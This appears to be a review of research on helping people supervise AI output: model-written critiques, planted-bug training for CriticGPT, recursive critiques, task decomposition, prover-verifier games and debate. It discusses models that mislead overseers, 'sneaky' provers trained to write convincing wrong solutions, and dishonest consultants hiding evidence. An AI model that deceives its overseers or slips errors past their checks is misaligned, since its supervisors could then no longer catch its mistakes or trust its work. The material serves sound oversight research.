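The critiques did not noticeably slow people down. In an earlier test, annotators took 6.3 minutes per summary and found 0.74 flaws without critiques, took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06 flaws with four critiques, and took 6.3 minutes and found 1.31 flaws with eight. They apparently saved as much time on searching as they spent reading critiques.

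Annotators also rated summaries lower when they had help. On the model's own summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share in which annotators found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. These summaries had no planted flaws, so annotators may have noticed more real problems or accepted bad complaints. The misleading summaries suggest some of both. The people who wrote them judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, against 73% of those listed without it. Because annotators listed more flaws with help, the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

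### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

Critiques can only help with flaws that the critic can put into words. A model may correctly give an answer a low score without being able to explain what is wrong with it, much as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how.

To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and then picked the better one by two methods. The first used the model's own score for how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The second used a critique of each summary, which a person checked for validity and severity. If the scores lead to better picks than the critiques, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

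The scores did better on summaries and one kind of logic puzzle, and larger models did not narrow the gap on summaries. The critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, partly because a program with the right answers checked those critiques and could discard the mistaken ones, while nothing corrected the scores.

The gap may be partly harmless, since a score can reflect clues such as a writing style that often accompanies flawed summaries. But if a model can produce wrong answers whose flaws its critic cannot explain, annotators will tend to approve them and training will favour them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the gap as particularly important for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

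A model's critique can also catch a bug that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier to detect planted bugs in code. In the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score is therefore a poor measure of what a model can detect.

Later work suggests that how developers train a critic affects the gap. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic only when its advice improves an answer makes the advice more helpful but does little to improve the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A two-stage method improved both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic's reward levelled off early in training. When the researchers instead rewarded it for matching the true labels, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well,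 so the original training had not brought out an ability the critic already had.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate critiques that people had written. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train a critic for code, which they called CriticGPT. The process had five steps:

1. **Planting bugs.** Annotators edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
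2. **Rating critiques.** The same annotator compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, invented a problem or included trivial complaints. They also ranked the critiques overall.
3. **Training a reward model.** The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
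4. **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. **Searching for a better critique.** For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and selected one using the reward model and a bonus for length.

Planting bugs made the second step much easier. An annotator who has inserted a bug can see at once whether a critique mentions it, but an annotator judging unmodified code may not know what to look for. Annotators agreed more about which critique was better when they knew of a bug in the code. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

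The search in the last step works because every comment in a critique starts by quoting some of the code. The program forces the critic to start a new quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds, it picks the critique with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.5, the totals are 4.0 and 4.9, so it picks the longer one. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented problems and trivial complaints. The bonus lets developers adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

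McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between invented and missed bugs is best for RLHF. Finding out would require separate training data for each setting, which they considered too expensive to collect. An invented bug can lead an annotator to reject a good answer, and a missed bug can lead them to approve a bad one, so the best balance depends on how well annotators recognise bad critiques.

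### What the critic and the annotators contributed

The annotators who reviewed code for comparison with CriticGPT reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Other annotators, who compared critiques without knowing who had written them, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural errors that an earlier annotator had caught.

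McAleese and colleagues attribute the annotators' weaker results mainly to their making fewer comments when they worked alone. They add that annotators sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library and that some bugs were hard to spot. The smaller number of comments is consistent with annotators stopping their search too early.

Some annotators received a critique from CriticGPT that they could edit before submitting it. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. On code with planted bugs, however, they did not cover more than CriticGPT did by itself, as would be expected if people mostly deleted comments.

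People working with CriticGPT can improve its critiques by deleting bad comments. For the same coverage of natural errors, these human-model teams produced fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than any version of the critic alone. But annotators did not clearly prefer the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's. They chose the teams' critiques over unassisted human critiques 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, and the margins of error overlap.

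Planted bugs differ from the mistakes models typically make. Those in the study were more severe than the natural errors and harder for people to catch. After reinforcement learning, the critic tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, although the search made its critiques more comprehensive again. Someone had already found each of the natural errors, so testing on them leaves out errors that people usually miss.

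### Answers first rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Where the critic raised a problem, another annotator reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second annotator working without critiques gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

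The 24% covers only answers in which the critic raised a problem, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques reveal four times as many errors. Suppose 1,000 answers are rated flawless and the critic raises a problem in 200 of them. Reviewers would confirm a serious problem in 48, fewer than the 60 that second annotators would mark down. If the critic raised problems in 400, reviewers would confirm 96. The critic finds more errors in total only if it flags more than a quarter of the answers.

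The critic makes reviewing more efficient. Reviewers who looked only at flagged answers confirmed a serious problem in about one review in four, while second annotators marked down about one answer in 17. Some of this gain comes from choosing which answers to review, and some may come from helping the reviewer see the flaw. Showing reviewers the flagged answers without the critiques would separate the two effects. This test would also help show how often a critique persuades someone to mark down a sound answer, a form of over-reliance.

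### Choosing between two answers

The experiments so far mostly asked people to find flaws, but in preference feedback people compare answers. OpenAI researchers twice tested whether critiques help people choose better between two answers, with disappointing results.

Saunders and colleagues planned to study comparisons. They took the majority verdict of five unassisted annotators as the reference label and measured whether critiques helped a single annotator match it. Annotators worked faster with critiques. Human-written critiques also produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but the gain from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise. Because comparisons required far more labels to show any effect, the team switched to studying the task of finding flaws.

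A rough calculation shows why comparisons are harder to study. Suppose critiques raise an annotator's chance of noticing a flaw from 27% to 45%, as in the experiment with misleading summaries, and annotators who miss the flaw choose at random. This 18-point gain in noticing flaws then raises the accuracy of comparisons by only 9 points, from 63.5% to 72.5%.

Using a majority verdict as the reference label hides more of the gain. If five unassisted annotators are each right 63.5% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 74% of the time. Measured against that verdict, the gain shrinks from 9 points to about 4. Detecting a gain of about 4 points takes well over ten times as many judgements as detecting the original 18 points. If the flawed answer also looks better, the majority will often prefer it, and an annotator who notices the flaw will then count as wrong.

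McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, in which one solution passed a set of tests and the other failed. Annotators had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and some saw one model-written critique of each solution. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power. The model needed many attempts to find passing solutions to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution. They also used an early critic without the search. Current models could do much better, but they also solve harder problems, so the test would need new pairs of solutions that today's annotators struggle to tell apart.

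Even if annotators become more accurate, the reward model may still favour a flawed answer when more than half of them miss the flaw and choose that answer.

### From better labels to better models

The purpose of helping annotators is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare final models trained with and without critique assistance, but they did not run it because of the cost. They assume that if annotators catch more bugs, the resulting model will be better.

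"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" acknowledges that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and that a consistent bias in the labels can damage RLHF. In the file-path example, CriticGPT also criticised the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything more. If annotators regularly accepted such criticisms, the labels would contain fewer random errors but more systematic ones, and the reward model could learn to favour needlessly complicated code.

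OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to build similar critics into its labelling process. It also reported that annotators sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. Neither this announcement nor the paper compares the resulting models.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the closest later test, which measured how different kinds of help for annotators affected a reward model. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of comparisons. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw notes written by a language model, such as what a good answer should contain and how to judge that pair. For the third, they followed a full checking procedure with search engines, chatbots and tools for running code.

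| Help for annotators | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes written by a model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, the researchers had trained a reward model on each set and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from unassisted labels is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gain from the full procedure is large enough. This is encouraging evidence that helping annotators can improve the reward model. However, the notes were guidance on how to judge the answers, not critiques, and the full procedure combined several kinds of help. The comparison also does not show whether a language model trained with the reward model would behave better.

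*EnGRICH* (2026) uses human-written critiques to train a reward model. The researchers kept 60,000 preference comparisons fixed and added human critiques to none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. More critiques consistently improved the reward model's benchmark results and the quality of the critiques it wrote, and even the smaller amounts helped. This suggests that the reasons for a choice provide useful information beyond the choice itself. If critiques from people working with a critic model had the same effect, developers could train on both the critiques and the improved labels.

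### Longer tasks

CriticGPT reviewed short, single-file pieces of code, and its comments worked best for bugs that could be traced to one place. An agent may edit many files, and a bug can arise from how two of them interact.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run code. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Further training improved it again. The reviewer's comments go to software engineers deciding whether to accept a change rather than to annotators, but both groups have limited time to check a model's comments.

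The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They estimate the value of showing a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a serious bug would waste 60 minutes if nobody caught it, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. For a minor bug that would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%.

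Engineers changed their code in response to 53% of the comments on human-written changes and 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These rates are only a rough measure of the comments' accuracy, because an engineer can follow bad advice or ignore a correct comment about something trivial.

Trębacz and colleagues use a different balance when a critic's verdict goes straight into training. They try to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate more false alarms, since nobody has to read them. Preference feedback falls between the two cases. An annotator has to spend time on each comment, but the annotator's choice also becomes training data, so a missed error can affect the model's later behaviour.

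Critics can also comment on individual steps of a long task. In *CAST* (2026), a critic reviews each action that a tool-using agent proposes, and the agent revises the actions the critic rejects. The researchers then train the agent on the runs that succeeded. Annotators don't have to judge each step, but the method needs an automatic way to tell whether the whole task succeeded.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) aims to direct people to the decisions in a coding agent's work that most need checking. Its benchmark includes requirements that the agent omitted and changes to what the code does. A model proposed those changes, and human reviewers verified them. McAleese and colleagues had suggested having models plant bugs, because the results might be closer to the errors models make naturally.

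### Critiques of critiques

Critics make mistakes, so their critiques need checking too. If the task has a known answer, software can do some of the checking. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one, and keeps a critique only if the stronger model reaches the right answer after reading it. A second check removes vague or irrelevant critiques that happened to come before a correct revision. For tasks without a known answer, people may have to judge the critiques themselves, as they did for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of model-written critiques of single steps in agents' work.

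In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025; not the team that tested misleading outputs) propose critiquing the critiques as well. They suggest that if judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, judging a critique of a critique may be easier still. A mathematical proof, for instance, may be hard to check directly, but with a critique the reader knows which steps to examine.

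The first test involved 32 graduates, most of whom worked full-time in data annotation. At the first level, people answered multiple-choice questions. At the second, other people read two of those answers and the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, people also read two critiques before answering. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows a majority vote among critiques that took a similar total effort.

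| Test | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and people became more confident. But the critique of critiques improved much less on a vote than on a single critique. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points, and the critique of critiques never beat the vote by three or more questions. It also took a lot of human work, about 74 minutes per mathematics question for two answers, two critiques and a final judgement.

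People have less work to do if a model produces everything except the final judgement. Wen and colleagues tested this on questions that were too hard for most of their annotators, who on their own correctly answered only 44% in mathematics and 34% in English. After reading two answers from the larger of two models, the annotators got 69% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 63% for the model. Adding critiques raised their accuracy to 70%, but adding another level of critiques lowered it to 66%. That last level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model. The evidence supports using one or two levels more strongly than an indefinitely long chain.

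The choice of questions may also have made the task easier. Wen and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so on the remaining ones it sometimes produced a correct answer for the annotator to recognise. The experiment did not include cases where the model consistently makes the same mistake, in which both answers and all the critiques may repeat it.

Models did poorly when they made the final judgment. Unlike debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, Wen and colleagues' method lets the judge reject both answers and give a third, but these models almost never managed to do so. Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when given one correct and one incorrect answer, but only 1.1% of the time when given two incorrect ones.

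## Smaller pieces and answers that are easier to check

A critique gives the annotator an opinion about an answer, and that opinion may be wrong. Developers can also simplify the annotator's task without offering an opinion, either by dividing the judgement into smaller ones that are each quick to make or by training the model to write answers that are easier to check.

### Summarising a book in pieces

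An annotator who compares two summaries of a novel first has to read the novel. This took over 12 hours on average for the annotators who worked with Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to train a model to summarise whole books, so they divided the task:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words each.
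2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages in view.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The model summarises those summaries in turn, usually through two more levels, until one summary covers the book.

At every level, annotators compare two summaries of the same text, which is a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of joined summaries at higher levels. They judge coverage, accuracy and coherence against that text alone. The instructions also ask them to judge how well each summary uses its length, so they measure a 100-word summary against what 100 words could achieve. Length had no significant effect on the quality ratings, but the researchers did not test how annotators would have chosen without this instruction.

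Annotators needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the measured time down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

Splitting a book into passages saves time only if people judge a sample of them. One comparison for each of 200 passages, at four minutes each, would take over 13 hours, which is longer than reading the book. But a model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on pieces from every part.

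Annotators then read 40 new books in full and rated the final summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulate from one level to the next. If each level keeps a given fact right 95% of the time, the fact is still right after four levels only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), even though no annotator has seen an error rate above 5%. Annotators at the higher levels treat the lower-level summaries as true, so they cannot notice mistakes carried over from them.

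Wu, Ouyang and colleagues thought that letting annotators consult the original text might reduce this problem. They decided against it partly because their models could process only about 1,500 words at once, a limit current models don't have.

### Marking errors sentence by sentence

Annotators can also judge an answer one sentence at a time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) showed annotators short answers to factual questions, along with the source passages. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, sentences with wrong or unsupported facts, and any information missing from the answer as a whole.

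The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. In their example, someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The language model wrongly replies that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. Ordinary RLHF gives the whole reply one score. The reward model for facts instead scores the first sentence −0.5 and the second +0.5, so training discourages only the false one. The resulting language model made fewer errors of all three types than one trained on ordinary comparisons.

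Annotators spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors in one answer in detail or compared every pair among four answers, so marking errors did not save time. They agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better, although they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The study did not measure accuracy.

### Checklists

A checklist, or rubric, divides a judgement into separate questions. Suppose a user with one oven asks for a plan to cook dinner for six people, one of them vegetarian, by 7 pm. Instead of asking "Which plan is better?", the developer asks five yes-or-no questions about each plan:

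| Check | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Does every dish serve enough people? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a main course for the vegetarian? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the cooking time and temperature right for each dish? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the shopping list include every ingredient? | Yes | No |
| Does the timetable finish by 7 pm? | Yes | Yes |

Plan B's shopping list leaves out a lemon. The fourth check catches this, whereas a hurried annotator might never have compared the list with the recipes. Plan A's instructions are correct for each dish, but nobody can follow them all, because a roast that needs 160°C and a tart that needs 220°C are in the oven at the same time. Plan A still wins, passing five checks to Plan B's four. A sixth check about the oven would catch the problem, but someone has to foresee it. The developer would also have to decide how much more the oven conflict should count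 than the missing lemon.

Rubrics did worse than direct comparisons in a study of legal work. The lawyers who compared documents for Yang and colleagues also scored documents with rubrics written by legal experts. The better document received the higher rubric score 54% of the time, while lawyers preferred it in 67% of direct comparisons. Rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes per document against 1.92 minutes per comparison. At those rates, scoring three documents takes roughly 14 minutes, and comparing all three pairs takes about six.

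The gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in time. Two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage was associated with length. Without that portion, their accuracy falls from 67% to about 56%, hardly better than that of the rubrics, whose scores may also partly reflect length. The rubrics may also have used the wrong criteria. On about three-quarters of individual criteria, two documents of different quality received the same points. The researchers had varied qualities such as analytical depth and nuance, which are hard to break into separate criteria.

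Experts' scores on separate criteria don't always match their overall opinion. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that agreement between the two varied substantially among experts. Some experts probably cared about something the criteria left out, or weighted the criteria differently.

How much people agree seems to depend heavily on the kind of question they are asked. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts making aesthetic judgements agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores from 1 to 5. One expert gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Wu, Hu and colleagues found more agreement on separate errors than on comparisons, probably because whether a source supports a sentence is a more definite question than which answer is better overall. These findings favour yes-or-no checks on concrete facts over ratings of general qualities.

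An annotator's overall impression can also influence their answer to every check, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found a related weakness in AI raters, which leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered a batch of checks together and usually did better with one check at a time. Developers could try giving people one check at a time too, but they should not judge the result only by how much annotators agree with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made AI raters agree more with one another but no more with people.

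### When division fails

A text, like Plan A, can be wrong even if every part of it passes a check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models sometimes mix facts about different people or things that share a name, so a paragraph of true facts can describe no real person or thing. Four widely used models scored over 10% lower on accuracy when the scoring accounted for this.

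Part of a text can also be misread without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. An annotator who saw only the passage could easily approve that summary, and annotators at higher levels would then read about a proposal that never happened. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues add that small signs of love or resentment may be too minor to appear in any chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book.

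People can detect some faults with very little context. Ought (2020), a research organisation, wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review. Participants who saw just the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judgments of the separate supporting steps distinguished them better, because some steps in the arguments for false claims were implausible on their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that answering subtasks without seeing the model's answer may also reduce people's over-reliance on the model.

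In harder work, the parts may themselves be matters of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whoever combines the verdicts needs to know whether their possible errors are connected. Suppose five experiments each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these errors are independent, all five will mislead in one case out of 100,000. If all five experiments rest on the same doubtful assumption, they could all mislead in one case out of ten. A person who has studied only one experiment cannot tell which figure applies.

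### Reorganising an answer

Developers can restructure the answer instead of dividing up the judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had a model rewrite faulty programs as sets of small functions, each with a description of its purpose. Each rewrite had to give the same outputs on test cases as the original, so the faults remained. Thirty programmers then tried to repair the programs.

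| Programmers | Repaired in original form | Repaired after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts reached the same quality in 12 minutes instead of 40, though they gained very little on easy problems. Repairing a program is more work than comparing two, but both require finding the fault.

How a program is divided affects how easily people can repair it. The model learned from records of earlier repairs which divisions help. When people guessed which of two divisions would be more useful, they were right 49.5% of the time, about what chance would give. Asking annotators which division they prefer may therefore reveal little about which one helps them find errors.

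### Training a model to write checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's solutions more legible, meaning easier for a reader to check, using primary-school maths problems with known answers. In the helpful role, a large model called the prover should solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it should write a wrong solution that looks right. A much smaller model, the verifier, predicts whether each solution is correct.

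Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions written in earlier rounds, and the prover then learns to convince the new verifier. Write s for the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions written to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is:

- s, if s is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky)
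- −s, if s is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or below

When s is 0.8, a correct helpful solution scores 0.8 and a wrong one scores −0.8. A correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average gets −1, so correctness alone does not guarantee a positive score. The next verifier can learn from the plausible mistakes in the sneaky solutions.

The verifier stands in for a person with little time, so the researchers tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to check. In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which solved fewer problems.

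A smaller pilot with ten people suggested that the sneaky solutions became harder to catch. But participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The method needs known answers, which preference feedback often lacks. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. People's accuracy did not change significantly, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. The researchers hope a model trained on problems with known answers will also write legibly about other problems, but they did not test this.

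### The cost of legibility and whether it lasts

The legible model solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. It would be hard to justify in a product, since users would get more wrong answers, even though they could spot them more easily.

Using a second model might avoid the tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver to be correct, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original method. The translations became shorter and better structured, but no people tested them. A translation also may not show how the solver reached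 its answer, though this matters little to an annotator who only has to decide whether the solution is correct.

Legibility is unlikely to survive further training that rewards only correctness. Kirchner and colleagues started with a model trained partly on human-written mathematics, and people could judge its solutions reliably. When they trained it only to be correct, its solutions grew longer, began to solve each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. They did not try this training on a model that had already learned to be legible, but nothing in the correctness reward would preserve that legibility.

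*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the legibility of current reasoning models is mostly a side effect of how developers train them. Training for efficiency has condensed the reasoning of models such as GPT-OSS-120B, which affects how much weaker models can learn from it. Developers who want legible answers would probably have to keep rewarding legibility in every later stage of training, or add a translator at the end.

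## Debate and dialogue before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and each can point out the other's errors, so the annotator sees both sides of the argument instead of the one side a critique gives. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone. It has helped people in some experiments and made no difference in others, apparently depending on whether they could read the evidence themselves.

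### How a debate narrows the question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut this, the judge can pick Bali without comparing the two places in every respect.

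A debate can also settle questions that are far too long for the judge to work through. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this on the half he chose. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

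Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, agents win by being honest, and a judge can reasonably believe a statement that the opponent has failed to refute. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting. It could fail if judges cling to false beliefs or cannot understand even the one step in dispute.

### Readers who could open the text

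Most of the human experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mainly science fiction stories. At 240 words a minute, a story of that length takes about 21 minutes to read.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story. Everyone could open the story. In one condition they also saw short extracts that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and in another they saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

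*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to an earlier design in which neither argument responded to the other. The researchers also chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgement. When judges saw only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and they abstained in the remaining cases. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

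### Judges who could not open the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people, mostly competitive debaters from New York University, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the interface marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. To represent the cost of the judge's time, the researchers scored each judgement as:

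score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who is 80% sure and well calibrated has an expected score of −0.72. If another round made them 90% sure, this would improve by 0.25, well above the 0.05 deducted for the round. If it made them only 82% sure, the improvement would be 0.04, so they should stop.

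Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly chosen answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who stopped immediately and gave both answers even odds would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

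In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out evidence that the adviser was hiding. An opposing debater can supply that evidence, but the judge still has to notice it. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

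When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 often reused quotations, and it was bad at defending wrong answers, which made the dishonest adviser easy to catch.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. Software checked the quotations against the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after three rounds, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

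In tests with AI judges, selecting debaters for persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the debater with the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. Human judges also did worse with less persuasive debaters, though on a different set of questions. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate.

Consultancy is a harsh baseline because the assistant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas developers normally train an assistant to give the answer it finds most likely. The gain of about 10 points in both experiments therefore measures the value of an opponent when the adviser may be dishonest, and it probably overstates what an opponent would add to an ordinary assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which the strongest baseline was double consultancy, where two advisers argue separately for the two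 answers.

### Questioning one unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested plain conversation with a chatbot. People had five minutes to answer a four-option QuALITY question. They had the story open and could ask the chatbot, which had been given the full text, anything they wanted.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
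|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with chatbot | 86.0% |

The pairs beat the chatbot because people could check some of what it told them. One participant's most reliable method was to ask a question, then ask for a quotation containing the answer. Others searched the story for distinctive words in the chatbot's replies. They found the chatbot less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up.

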